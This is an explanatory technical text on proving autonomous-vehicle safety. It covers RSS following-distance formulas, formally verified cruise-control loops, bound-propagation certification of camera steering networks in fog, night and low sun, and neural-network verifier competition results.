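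Waymo's next recall concerned both perception and rules. In April and May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, sometimes by driving between cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. By 29 June, Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars to improve recognition and change the priorities. In late November, it issued another recall for driving in closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that this recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that a separate one was issued because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*,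 California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways days earlier, and the company was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault.

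## A following distance that can be proved safe

Uber's software had to predict where Herzberg would go, and it predicted wrongly. A car following another in the same lane can avoid most of this guesswork by assuming that the car ahead may brake as hard as possible at any moment, and keeping enough distance to stop behind it even then. An exact formula gives this distance, and several groups have proved that a car that keeps it will not run into the car ahead. The proofs depend on assumptions about brakes and sensors, which draw most of the criticism.

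### The minimum gap

Let the rear car travel at speed v and the front car at speed u. Four more numbers describe the worst behaviour that the engineer is prepared to allow for:

- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car can take to start braking.
- a is the highest acceleration the rear car might have during that time.
- b is the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking the front car will apply.

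In the worst case, the front car brakes at B immediately and stops after u²/2B metres. The rear car is accelerating at that moment. It covers vρ + aρ²/2 metres during the response time, reaches a speed of v + aρ, and needs another (v + aρ)²/2b metres to stop. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

minimum gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 2 m/s² for a, 4 for b and 8 for B. With these values, if the response time is 0.5 seconds and both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

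The two-second rule gives 60 metres at this speed. In the worst case the assumptions allow, a car following at that distance would hit the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h. At 10 m/s, the two-second rule gives 20 metres, although the formula requires only 14. A fixed time gap is too short at high speeds and too long at low ones because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The result depends heavily on the assumed limits, above all on b:

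| Change to the 30 m/s example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Rear car never accelerates during the response time | 71 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 103 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 19 m |
| Wet road halves both braking figures | 143 m |

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it would not guarantee safety if they could collide earlier and still have stopping points in the right order. Hasuo's proof rules this out when b is smaller than B. While both cars brake, the front car loses speed faster. If the rear car is slower at first, the gap may grow for a while, but once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula covers both.

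The argument fails if b is larger than B, for instance if an engineer sets them for a car with excellent brakes following a heavy truck with poor ones. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, pointed out this case and added a term for it. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the truck travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The original formula gives a negative number, which implies that any gap is safe. But the gap shrinks by about 11 metres before the two speeds match, so if the car started any closer, it would hit the truck while both were still moving.

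### The rule as a control loop

Hasuo's proof covers a single emergency. On a real drive, the car makes a new decision several times a second, and each decision to accelerate could leave it unable to stop in time. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that a controller that keeps applying the rule stays safe however long it runs. They used KeYmaera, a theorem-proving program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Its successor is KeYmaera X.

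Both programs use differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden decisions. Differential equations describe the motion. For example, x′ = v means that the position x changes at rate v. Program steps describe the decisions, and a step can leave a choice open, such as "pick any acceleration between −B and a". If α is a program and φ is a condition, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, whatever choices are made. A proof of [α]φ therefore covers every controller that makes only the choices α permits.

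*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the logic with a toy car that must stay at positions p above zero. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. If the controller picks only velocities for which p + Tv is above zero, the car cannot reach zero before the next decision, when the controller can apply the same test again.

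For real following, the controller sets acceleration instead of velocity, so the test has to look further ahead. Let x be the position of the rear car's front bumper and z the position of the front car's rear bumper. If both cars braked now, the rear car at b and the front car at B, they would stop at

rear stopping point = x + v²/2b

front stopping point = z + u²/2B

Call the distance between these two points the margin, M. In slightly simplified form, the loop of Loos and colleagues is:

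```
repeat any number of times:
    front car: pick any acceleration from −B to a
    rear car:  brake at b or harder
               or, if M > (1 + a/b)(vρ + aρ²/2),
                   pick any acceleration from −B to a
               or, if stopped, stay stopped
    both cars move for at most ρ seconds, without reversing
```

The condition on M is the minimum-gap formula rearranged. In the 30 m/s example, its right-hand side is 1.5 × 15.25, or 22.9 metres. The two stopping points coincide when the gap is 56.25 metres, and adding 22.9 metres gives the same 79 metres as before.

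### Why the loop stays safe

The invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and M is greater than zero. The proof must show that if the invariant holds at the start of a cycle, it still holds at the end, for every choice the cars can make.

The front car cannot reduce the margin. If its acceleration is e, its position changes at rate u and its braking distance at rate ue/B, so its stopping point moves at speed u(1 + e/B). This speed is never negative, because e is never below −B. The stopping point stays still when the car brakes as hard as possible and otherwise moves forwards.

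By the same calculation, the rear car's stopping point moves at v(1 + c/b), where c is the rear car's acceleration. If the car brakes at b or harder, c is −b or lower, so the stopping point does not move or moves backwards, which preserves the margin.

If the rear car accelerates at a for the full ρ seconds, its stopping point advances by (1 + a/b)(vρ + aρ²/2) metres. It advances less if the car accelerates more gently or the controller makes its next decision sooner. The controller permits acceleration only when M is larger than this amount, so some margin remains at the end of the cycle, when the car can brake if it needs to. If the car is stopped and stays stopped, its stopping point doesn't move.

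The cars also never touch on the way. Suppose the gap shrank to zero while M was still positive. Then u²/2B would be larger than v²/2b, and because b is no larger than B, u would be larger than v. The front car would then be pulling away, so the gap would be growing, which contradicts the assumption that it had just shrunk to zero.

For example, suppose the cars are 70 metres apart and both travelling at 30 m/s. M is 13.75 metres, less than the required 22.9, so the rear car must brake. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second while the front car keeps its speed, the rear car slows to 28 m/s and M grows to 28.75 metres. This is more than the 21.4 metres required at the lower speed, so the controller may accelerate the car again.

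### From two cars to a motorway, and what is left out

Loos and colleagues extended their proof to any number of cars in any number of lanes. They treated a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another, and allowed it only if the car would be a safe distance behind its new leader and ahead of its new follower. In their system no car ever has to accelerate for the sake of another. If a lane change could require the car ahead to speed up and the car behind to slow down, a car caught between two lane changes might have to do both at once. Reaction delays also don't add up along a line of cars, because each car keeps enough distance to stop behind its leader by itself.

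Prebet and colleagues return to a single straight lane with one other car, but add the cars' length and a top speed to the model. They also cover a car coming up from behind, in which case the controlled car may have to accelerate to avoid being hit. The test uses the acceleration the controller proposes instead of always assuming the maximum. In the 30 m/s example, the car may hold its speed at any gap above 71 metres, but needs more than 79 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s².

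Their theorem holds on what they call an infinite time horizon. Many other methods compute where a system could get to within a fixed period, such as the next ten seconds, and prove nothing about what happens after that. An invariant has no such limit, because the same condition holds at the start of every cycle, so the guarantee lasts as long as the system runs. The 2011 proof also holds on an infinite time horizon.

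The rear car's response time and braking force can also vary during the drive, as long as the time between decisions never exceeds T and the brakes always deliver at least the minimum force. The front car can change its acceleration several times between two of the rear car's decisions. This makes the model more realistic, because a real car's computers don't run at perfectly regular intervals and its brakes warm up. KeYmaera X checked the theorem for the following car in about 15 seconds, using some 21,000 steps.

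The 2025 model has no steering, curves or lane changes, so it doesn't cover another driver pulling into the gap. Neither model includes measurement errors in distance or speed, and in both a chosen acceleration takes effect immediately. Uber's car, with its original limit on how fast braking could build up, took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. An engineer applying the formula to such a car would have to include part of that delay in ρ.

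A proof about a model also doesn't rule out programming mistakes. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, addressed this by translating a verified controller into Python in a way that provably preserves its safety. For controllers without such a proof, they used ModelPlex, a tool that turns the verified model into a runtime monitor. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the collision that followed. Prebet and colleagues hold neural controllers to the proved rule in a similar way.

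### Mobileye's five rules

The formula became well known through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules published by Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage, since they calculated that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the software. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics:

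1. Do not hit someone from behind. This is the minimum-gap formula.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. Cars side by side must keep enough sideways distance that, if both drifted towards each other for the response time and then corrected, they would still not touch.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if there is room to stop.
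4. Be careful where visibility is limited. The car must allow for hidden road users, up to a speed that is reasonable for the place.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

A situation is dangerous when both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too small. A car's "proper response", the action it must then take, depends on which distance became too small last. If one car has been following another and the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake. If two cars have been driving side by side and one drifts across, the sideways distance is the last to become too small, so each must stop moving towards the other. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.

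The car works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and follows the most restrictive one. It can do this because the basic rules limit acceleration but never require it, a design choice Loos and colleagues had also made for lane changes.

Under these definitions, a driver or system is responsible for a crash if its failure to make the proper response caused it, and only then. Suppose a car swerves into your lane ten metres ahead and you hit it from behind. Its driver is to blame under the rules, because the car's sideways move caused the danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They also prove that if every road user obeyed the rules, nobody would collide, a result they call "utopia".

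*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as separating assertive driving, which it permits, from aggressive driving, which it forbids. Where the boundary should be depends on what a society accepts, so physics alone cannot determine it.

The original proofs were done by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the basic rules precisely in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* and found a few inconsistencies. They knew of no automatic tool that could even express the problem. Strauss and Mitsch later used KeYmaera X to verify the distances for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on. They also proved that these distances are minimal, meaning that if the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. They left the sideways rules for future work, partly because a car can reverse its sideways motion without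 stopping to change gear. Much of RSS has therefore not been checked by computer.

### Standards

Hasuo notes that participants in several standards efforts, notably IEEE 2846, advocated RSS. That standard, published in 2022, lists which assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. It does not require Mobileye's formula or set numerical values. The main idea it takes from RSS is that developers should state these assumptions openly, so that regulators and competitors can argue about them.

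UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes models of a competent driver to help authorities judge which collisions a system should be able to prevent. One of these models uses a reaction time, the rear car's comfortable braking and the front car's maximum braking to calculate a safe distance, much as RSS does. Loos and colleagues had already compared stopping points in the same way in 2011, so the resemblance does not prove that the model's designers took the idea from Mobileye.

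### Brakes that differ from the assumed ones

The rear car cannot determine the real value of B. Koopman and colleagues, who included an engineer from Mobileye's parent company Intel, list reasons why it could be higher than expected, including better tyres, upgraded brakes and a driver with stronger legs. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can.

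Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that if the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies and a crash may follow. But allowing for unlimited braking would mean assuming that every car ahead could stop instantly, which requires a following distance of 135 metres in the 30 m/s example. They want regulators to choose reasonable values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends this by comparison with human drivers, who don't expect the car in front to brake as hard as a race car.

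The seriousness of the problem depends on how b is defined. Hasuo defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, which leaves the car a reserve of harder braking. A car that follows at 79 metres and can actually brake at 8 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop, including half a second of acceleration before it brakes, so it would stop in time even if the car ahead halted instantly. Koopman and colleagues define b as the weakest braking the car is capable of, which leaves no reserve. If the front car then brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can hit it at up to 34 km/h. Setting b to the car's full braking power to shorten the gap also leaves no reserve.

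The rear car's braking is uncertain as well. Its brakes may be wet, worn or overheated, and in a tight bend its tyres use part of their grip for turning. A 6% downhill slope reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², which raises the minimum gap in the example from 79 to about 95 metres. The hardest case is when conditions change during a stop, for example when the front car brakes on dry asphalt and the car behind it reaches ice.

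If b and B were set for the worst road imaginable, the car would always drive as if on an icy hill, and few people would want to ride in it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The guarantee then holds if the car correctly identifies the conditions it is in. This is much easier to build than one rule for all roads, but it moves the uncertainty into the software that recognises ice or a worn tyre. That software faces the same kind of problem as Tesla's degradation detector.

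### Imperfect sensing

An engineer can allow for small, bounded errors in the measured gap and speeds by assuming the worst values within those bounds. If the measured gap may be 4 metres too long and the front car's measured speed 1 m/s too high, the car in the 30 m/s example should keep a measured gap of 87 metres instead of 79. Roohi and colleagues describe a general version of this method, in which the proof has to cover every course of events close to the measured one. But Koopman and colleagues point out that sensor noise has no strict upper limit, so a run of bad readings is always possible, however improbable.

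A safe following distance doesn't help if the software fails to detect the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately from the driving rules, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each subsystem fails about once in 30,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Developers could check the individual rates on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded data, instead of the billion hours needed to test the combined rate directly. The calculation doesn't hold if one cause can disable both subsystems, as fog can with a camera and a lidar.

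### Pedestrians

RSS applies the same reasoning to pedestrians, with different numbers. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the person accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, travelling half a metre in total. Cars must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the person. For someone running at 10 km/h, they say cars should not enter the runner's path closer than about 15 metres, but the formula gives only about 5 metres with the same values.

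Priority matters more than these distances. A car with a green light may assume that a person on the pavement at a crossing will wait. If the person steps out, the car must brake if it can still stop in time. If it can't, it is not responsible under the rules. Slowing down for everyone on a pavement would make city driving impractical, and human drivers don't do it. But they usually do slow down for a small child with a ball at the kerb, and a rule based only on priority doesn't require a car to do the same.

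In Tempe, RSS would have required Uber's car to brake in time if the software had tracked Herzberg's sideways movement. But the software often treated her as stationary, and a stationary person one lane away is well outside the half-metre circle.

### Traffic flow

Long gaps reduce how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,290 cars an hour with 79-metre gaps, 1,660 with 60-metre gaps and 2,160 with 45-metre gaps. Other drivers can also move into a 79-metre gap, and the following car then has to drop back to restore it.

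Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues meant RSS to avoid this kind of over-cautious driving. They reject always keeping enough distance to stop for a stationary car hidden by the one in front, because at 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², that distance is 45 metres, more than drivers normally keep. Yet with the sample values, RSS requires 79 metres. The required gap falls below 45 metres only if the car can be relied on to brake at 5.6 m/s² or harder. A car with good brakes can do that on a dry road, but passengers would find it unpleasant and the car would have less braking in reserve.

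A quicker response also shortens the safe gap. In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (2013), Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied cars that send each other updates by radio. The controller has to decide how long to wait for a message before assuming the worst. A longer wait makes the message more likely to arrive, but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime. In the formula, the wait is part of ρ, and an extra half-second adds 24 metres to the required gap at 30 m/s.

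### Avoiding blame and avoiding a crash

No car can be guaranteed never to be in a collision. A car boxed in by traffic can do nothing if the surrounding vehicles close in, and the only way to avoid ever being boxed in is to stay parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash. Hasuo adds that a clear rule would also benefit manufacturers by limiting their liabilities, which they currently cannot predict.

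A passenger cares more about being hurt than about who was at fault, and can be hurt in a crash that their own car did not cause. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s with a gap of 19 metres, which the formula permits if both can brake at 8 m/s². The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle 10 metres ahead of its bumper. The following car now has about 34 metres in which to stop, including the length of the car that swerved. If it needs half a second to react and has no free lane beside it, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 88 km/h.

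Under RSS, the following car is not to blame, because it was entitled to rely on the driver ahead keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party. This conflicts with Roohi and colleagues' requirement that any such system of rules find at least one party to blame for every crash, since otherwise a policy could declare everyone innocent without preventing any crashes.

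The fifth rule is meant to narrow the difference by requiring a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, but it offers less protection than the following distance does. The car plans its escape assuming that the other vehicle will either keep its current acceleration or brake to a stop. If the other driver also reacts, perhaps by swerving the same way, the plan can fail. The rule also applies only if an escape exists, and at a gap of 19 metres there often won't be one.

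## Bounding a steering network's error in fog, darkness and low sun

The proofs about following distance leave out perception by taking the gap to the next car as given. That isn't possible for a network like PilotNet, which steers directly from camera images. But the network's weights are known, so for a precisely defined set of images, a program can calculate limits that the steering command cannot exceed, a method called bound propagation. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applied bound propagation to four small steering networks in the CARLA simulator to find how far fog, night and low sun could shift their steering.

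### How bound propagation works

These networks consist mainly of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Suppose a toy network has two such units. Its only input is s, the strength of the fog from 0 (clear) to 1 (full), and its output is the change in steering in degrees:

first unit = max(0, s)

second unit = max(0, 2s − 1)

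output = first unit − second unit

The output is 0 in clear air and 1 − 1 = 0 in full fog, so tests at only those two strengths would find nothing wrong. In half-strength fog (s = 0.5), the second unit is still at zero and the network steers half a degree off. The true range of the output is 0 to 0.5.

The simplest bound propagation tracks each unit's range separately. Both units stay between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 1. These limits are correct but loose, because they combine the first unit's value in full fog with the second unit's value in clear air.

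Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method that keeps track of how the units depend on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's weighted sum y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit's output is never above

u(y − l) / (u − l)

and never below zero. In the toy network, the second unit's sum is 2s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The upper line is therefore (2s − 1 + 1)/2, or simply s. The first unit's sum is never negative, so its output is exactly s. The network's output is then at least s − s, which is 0, and at most s − 0, which is 1 in full fog. The lower limit is now exact, but the upper one is still twice the true maximum. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this substitution layer by layer from the output back to the input.

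Splitting the range of s into pieces and bounding each one separately tightens the result. With three equal pieces, the second unit stays either off or on throughout the first and last pieces, so the limits there are exact and the output never exceeds 0.33. The unit switches on within the middle piece, where the upper limit is 0.67. With 15 pieces, the overall limit falls to 0.53. If the tolerance were 0.6 degrees, the calculation would certify the network with 15 pieces but not with three.

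Limits from CROWN can be too wide but never too narrow, provided the program does its arithmetic correctly. If they fall within the tolerance, so does the output for every input in the set. If they don't, the network may be unsafe or the limits may just be loose. Exact methods take far longer. Zhang and colleagues note that one of them, Reluplex, could need several hours for a network of 300 units, whereas CROWN handled a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

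### Describing fog with a single number

Most research on verifying image networks has allowed every pixel to change independently by a small amount. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried this on a network that finds the centre of a Lego road for a small robot. They ran four verification programs through a common interface. Two could not process the network, one stopped with an error and one gave no verdict. Another program computed limits, but when each pixel of a normalised image could change by 0.01, the limits on the position of the road centre covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues see this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the program could also have produced such wide limits by overestimating the effect of those changes.

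Letting each pixel vary independently is also a poor way to model weather. A set large enough to contain a night-time view of the road also contains countless images that no camera could record. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) instead describes changes such as brightness, hue and rotation with one or two numbers. Extra layers in front of the network convert these numbers into an altered image, so the numbers are the only inputs the verifier has to bound. The paper points out that testing cannot cover a continuous range of changes, because a network that is correct at rotations of 30° and 30.00009° could still be wrong in between. The method certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as the same verifiers could with independent pixels, and splitting the range improved the results by a further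 100% to 300%.

Ghalan and colleagues blend two images from exactly the same position, one clear and one degraded:

image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

They took the pairs from the CARLA simulator because two real drives never match exactly. They had first tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. Their "low sun" condition puts the whole road in the shadow of the surrounding terrain, so the study does not cover glare.

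### Two roads and a steering tolerance

The simulated car drove at a constant 20 mph (8.94 m/s) on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. Each network received an image from one front camera five times a second and controlled only the steering. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images alone and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. A PilotNet-style network first learned to copy a conventional path-following controller, with extra rounds of DAgger. The networks for verification then learned to copy the PilotNet-style network.

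The two highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units. The two arterial networks, which needed larger images to drive well, have 50,944 and 101,888. Ghalan and colleagues made the networks wide instead of deep because adding depth with the same number of units made the limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. Solving the earlier drift formula for the steering error gives

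tolerance = 2L × 0.668 / v²T²

where the wheelbase L is 3.005 metres and T is how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. With T at 1.85 seconds, the tolerance is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, on which scale it is 0.0120. It would be far smaller at normal highway speeds. At 30 m/s, the same calculation allows an error of only 0.07 degrees.

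Ghalan and colleagues computed bounds on the deviation, which is how far the disturbance moves the steering from the same network's output on the clear image. They did this at points 1.6 seconds apart along each route, including 133 on the arterial. At each point they split the range of s into 16 pieces. With only four, one of the bounds had come to 1.07 times the tolerance. They then averaged the deviations along the route, keeping their signs, so that an error to the left offsets an error to the right. A network is certified for a condition if this average stays within the tolerance for every combination of strengths, including those in which the strength differs from point to point.

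### Where the calculation and the drives agreed

Each network also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training images | Condition | Greatest distance from lane centre | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear | Night | Left the lane | No |
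| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 0.30 m | No |
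| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The verdict matched the driving result in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. But there were only five certificates, four of them for the highway, where Ghalan and colleagues also chose the criterion and fitted T to the steering bias at which laps began to fail. The arterial is the fairer test because they kept T unchanged there.

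Both mismatches involve the mixed-trained network on the arterial, which drove cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified for either. Ghalan and colleagues found specific combinations of strengths that push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose limits do not explain the missing certificates. In these combinations, the strength varies along the road so that the steering always errs in the same direction. Each lap used one strength for the whole road, and no single strength has this effect. Real fog is patchy but unlikely to form the exact pattern that is worst for a particular network, and the pattern found for night is impossible because it would require night to turn into day and back every 14 metres. The missing certificates therefore do not mean that the car would leave its lane.

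The error bound for fog may still be a useful warning. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed networks for the arterial and tested their driving against a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

The calculation's advantage over testing is smaller than Ghalan and colleagues' comparison suggests. They stress that it takes a few minutes on one graphics processor and covers ten strengths at each of 133 points, which makes 10¹³³ combinations, far more than anyone could drive. But running the network on 1,330 images would find the worst combination, because the average is a sum of 133 terms and each term depends only on the strength at its own point. The worst combination is therefore the worst strength at every point. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten, which can matter, as the toy network showed. In a real drive the combinations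 would matter too, because each steering error changes what the camera sees next, but the calculation does not include this effect.

### Failures at full strength

On the arterial, the network trained in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in fog. Yet its average deviation in full-strength fog was only 0.69 times the tolerance, which should have been safe by the study's criterion. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failure to fog of intermediate strength, because the average deviation reaches 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41.

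This cannot be the explanation, because the laps took place in full-strength fog and the car never encountered s = 0.41. The same problem is more obvious in low sun, where the average was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60, and the car again left its lane at full strength. Low sun on the highway appears to be a third case, since the clear-trained network's average stayed within the tolerance at each individual strength but the car still left its lane. The table counts all three cases as agreement because the network had no certificate and the car failed. But the computed average was within the tolerance in the conditions the car drove in, so the criterion did not detect whatever went wrong.

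The intermediate fog result is also fragile. The ratio of the average to the tolerance grows with the square of T, so lowering T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would reduce the ratio from 1.01 to just below 1. At 1.5 seconds, a typical driver reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite in support of their value, the ratio would be 0.66. They report that the verdicts hold across a range of T that includes 1.5 seconds, but only for the highway.

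### What a certificate leaves out

Averaging along the route is one likely reason for the missed failures. Suppose a network steers perfectly at 123 of the 133 points but errs to the left by ten times the tolerance at the other ten, which are consecutive. Its average error is 100/133, or 0.75 times the tolerance, so it receives a certificate. But the error lasts about 16 seconds, and by the drift formula the car would cross the line in 0.6 seconds. Averaging can hide even larger errors when they are in opposite directions. A large error to the left on one bend cancels an equal error to the right on another a kilometre later, although the car would leave its lane at the first bend.

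Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because their first criterion, the worst single image, rejected networks that drove cleanly. They reason that a brief error that soon changes direction has little effect on the car's path, which is true when the opposite errors are close together. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would still tolerate these brief errors, but would not let errors far apart in time cancel. It would need limits at every steering command instead of every eighth, so the calculation would take about eight times as long, which is still feasible.

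The certificate also covers only the extra error that the disturbance causes. On the arterial, the mixed-trained network strayed up to 0.40 metres from the lane centre even in clear conditions, but the tolerance still allows the disturbance the full 0.668 metres. This may be why the network strayed further in low sun, its only certified condition, than at night, where it had no certificate. It used up the entire 0.668 metres in low sun but stayed within 0.30 metres at night.

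The calculation is also limited to 133 positions. It covers every strength of fog at each one, but not the views between them or from a car that has begun to drift off its path. The earlier analysis of compounding error showed that a network that copies an expert is often least accurate in those views. Covering them requires a proof that includes the car's motion as well as the network.

Finally, a blended image may not look like real fog of intermediate density. Suppose full-strength fog has 100-metre visibility, as in the earlier example. It leaves 9% of an object's contrast at 80 metres and 55% at 20 metres. Fog half as dense would leave 30% and 74%. A half-strength blend leaves 55% and 77%, so distant objects are much too clear. Raising s to 0.77 gives the right contrast at 80 metres but leaves only 65% at 20 metres, so no value of s is right at both distances. A blend of day and night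 is even less realistic, because it mixes sunlight with headlight beams. The worst strengths, s = 0.41 and 0.60, may therefore not match any weather a car could meet. Rendering intermediate fog in CARLA and driving through it would settle this for the simulator, but Ghalan and colleagues leave such drives to future work.

### The size limits of current verifiers

The largest network in the steering study has about 100,000 ReLU units. An annual competition shows how much further verifiers can go. Each program receives a network and a property, and must either prove the property or find a counterexample before time runs out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 programs. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with repeated splitting and other refinements. Its results on six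 of the tests were:

| Network | Parameters | Input values that may vary | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
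| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but fewer than two-thirds of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and these had only two or three layers because larger ones would have been too hard to verify. The size of the input set also matters, and some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. The properties for generated images of a vehicle ahead are the closest to the steering study, because five numbers control each whole image. α,β-CROWN settled nearly all of them, even though some of the networks are very large.

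A program can also settle a property by showing that the network violates it. All 36 results for traffic signs were counterexamples, so no program proved a sign-recognition network robust in even one case.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another verifier, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, but the organisers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to expose false claims of safety. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

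Building a verifier has become much easier. A team at Stony Brook University created one, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It came second and gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.

None of the tests involved a complete driving planner. Besides traffic signs, the tests closest to driving covered adaptive cruise control and a simplified object detector for 52-by-52-pixel images. A regulator applying the method to a commercial car would also need the network's weights from the manufacturer, because bound propagation cannot work from the car's behaviour alone.

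## Proving a whole control loop safe when part of it is a neural network

Bound propagation calculates limits on what a network can output for a given set of inputs. To show that a car is safe, engineers must also work out where those outputs take the car, what its sensors measure there, and how the network responds next. This is easiest when the network receives a measured distance and speed. It is harder with lidar readings, and hardest with camera images because no equation gives the image a camera will record from a given position.

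### Checking a network against a proved rule

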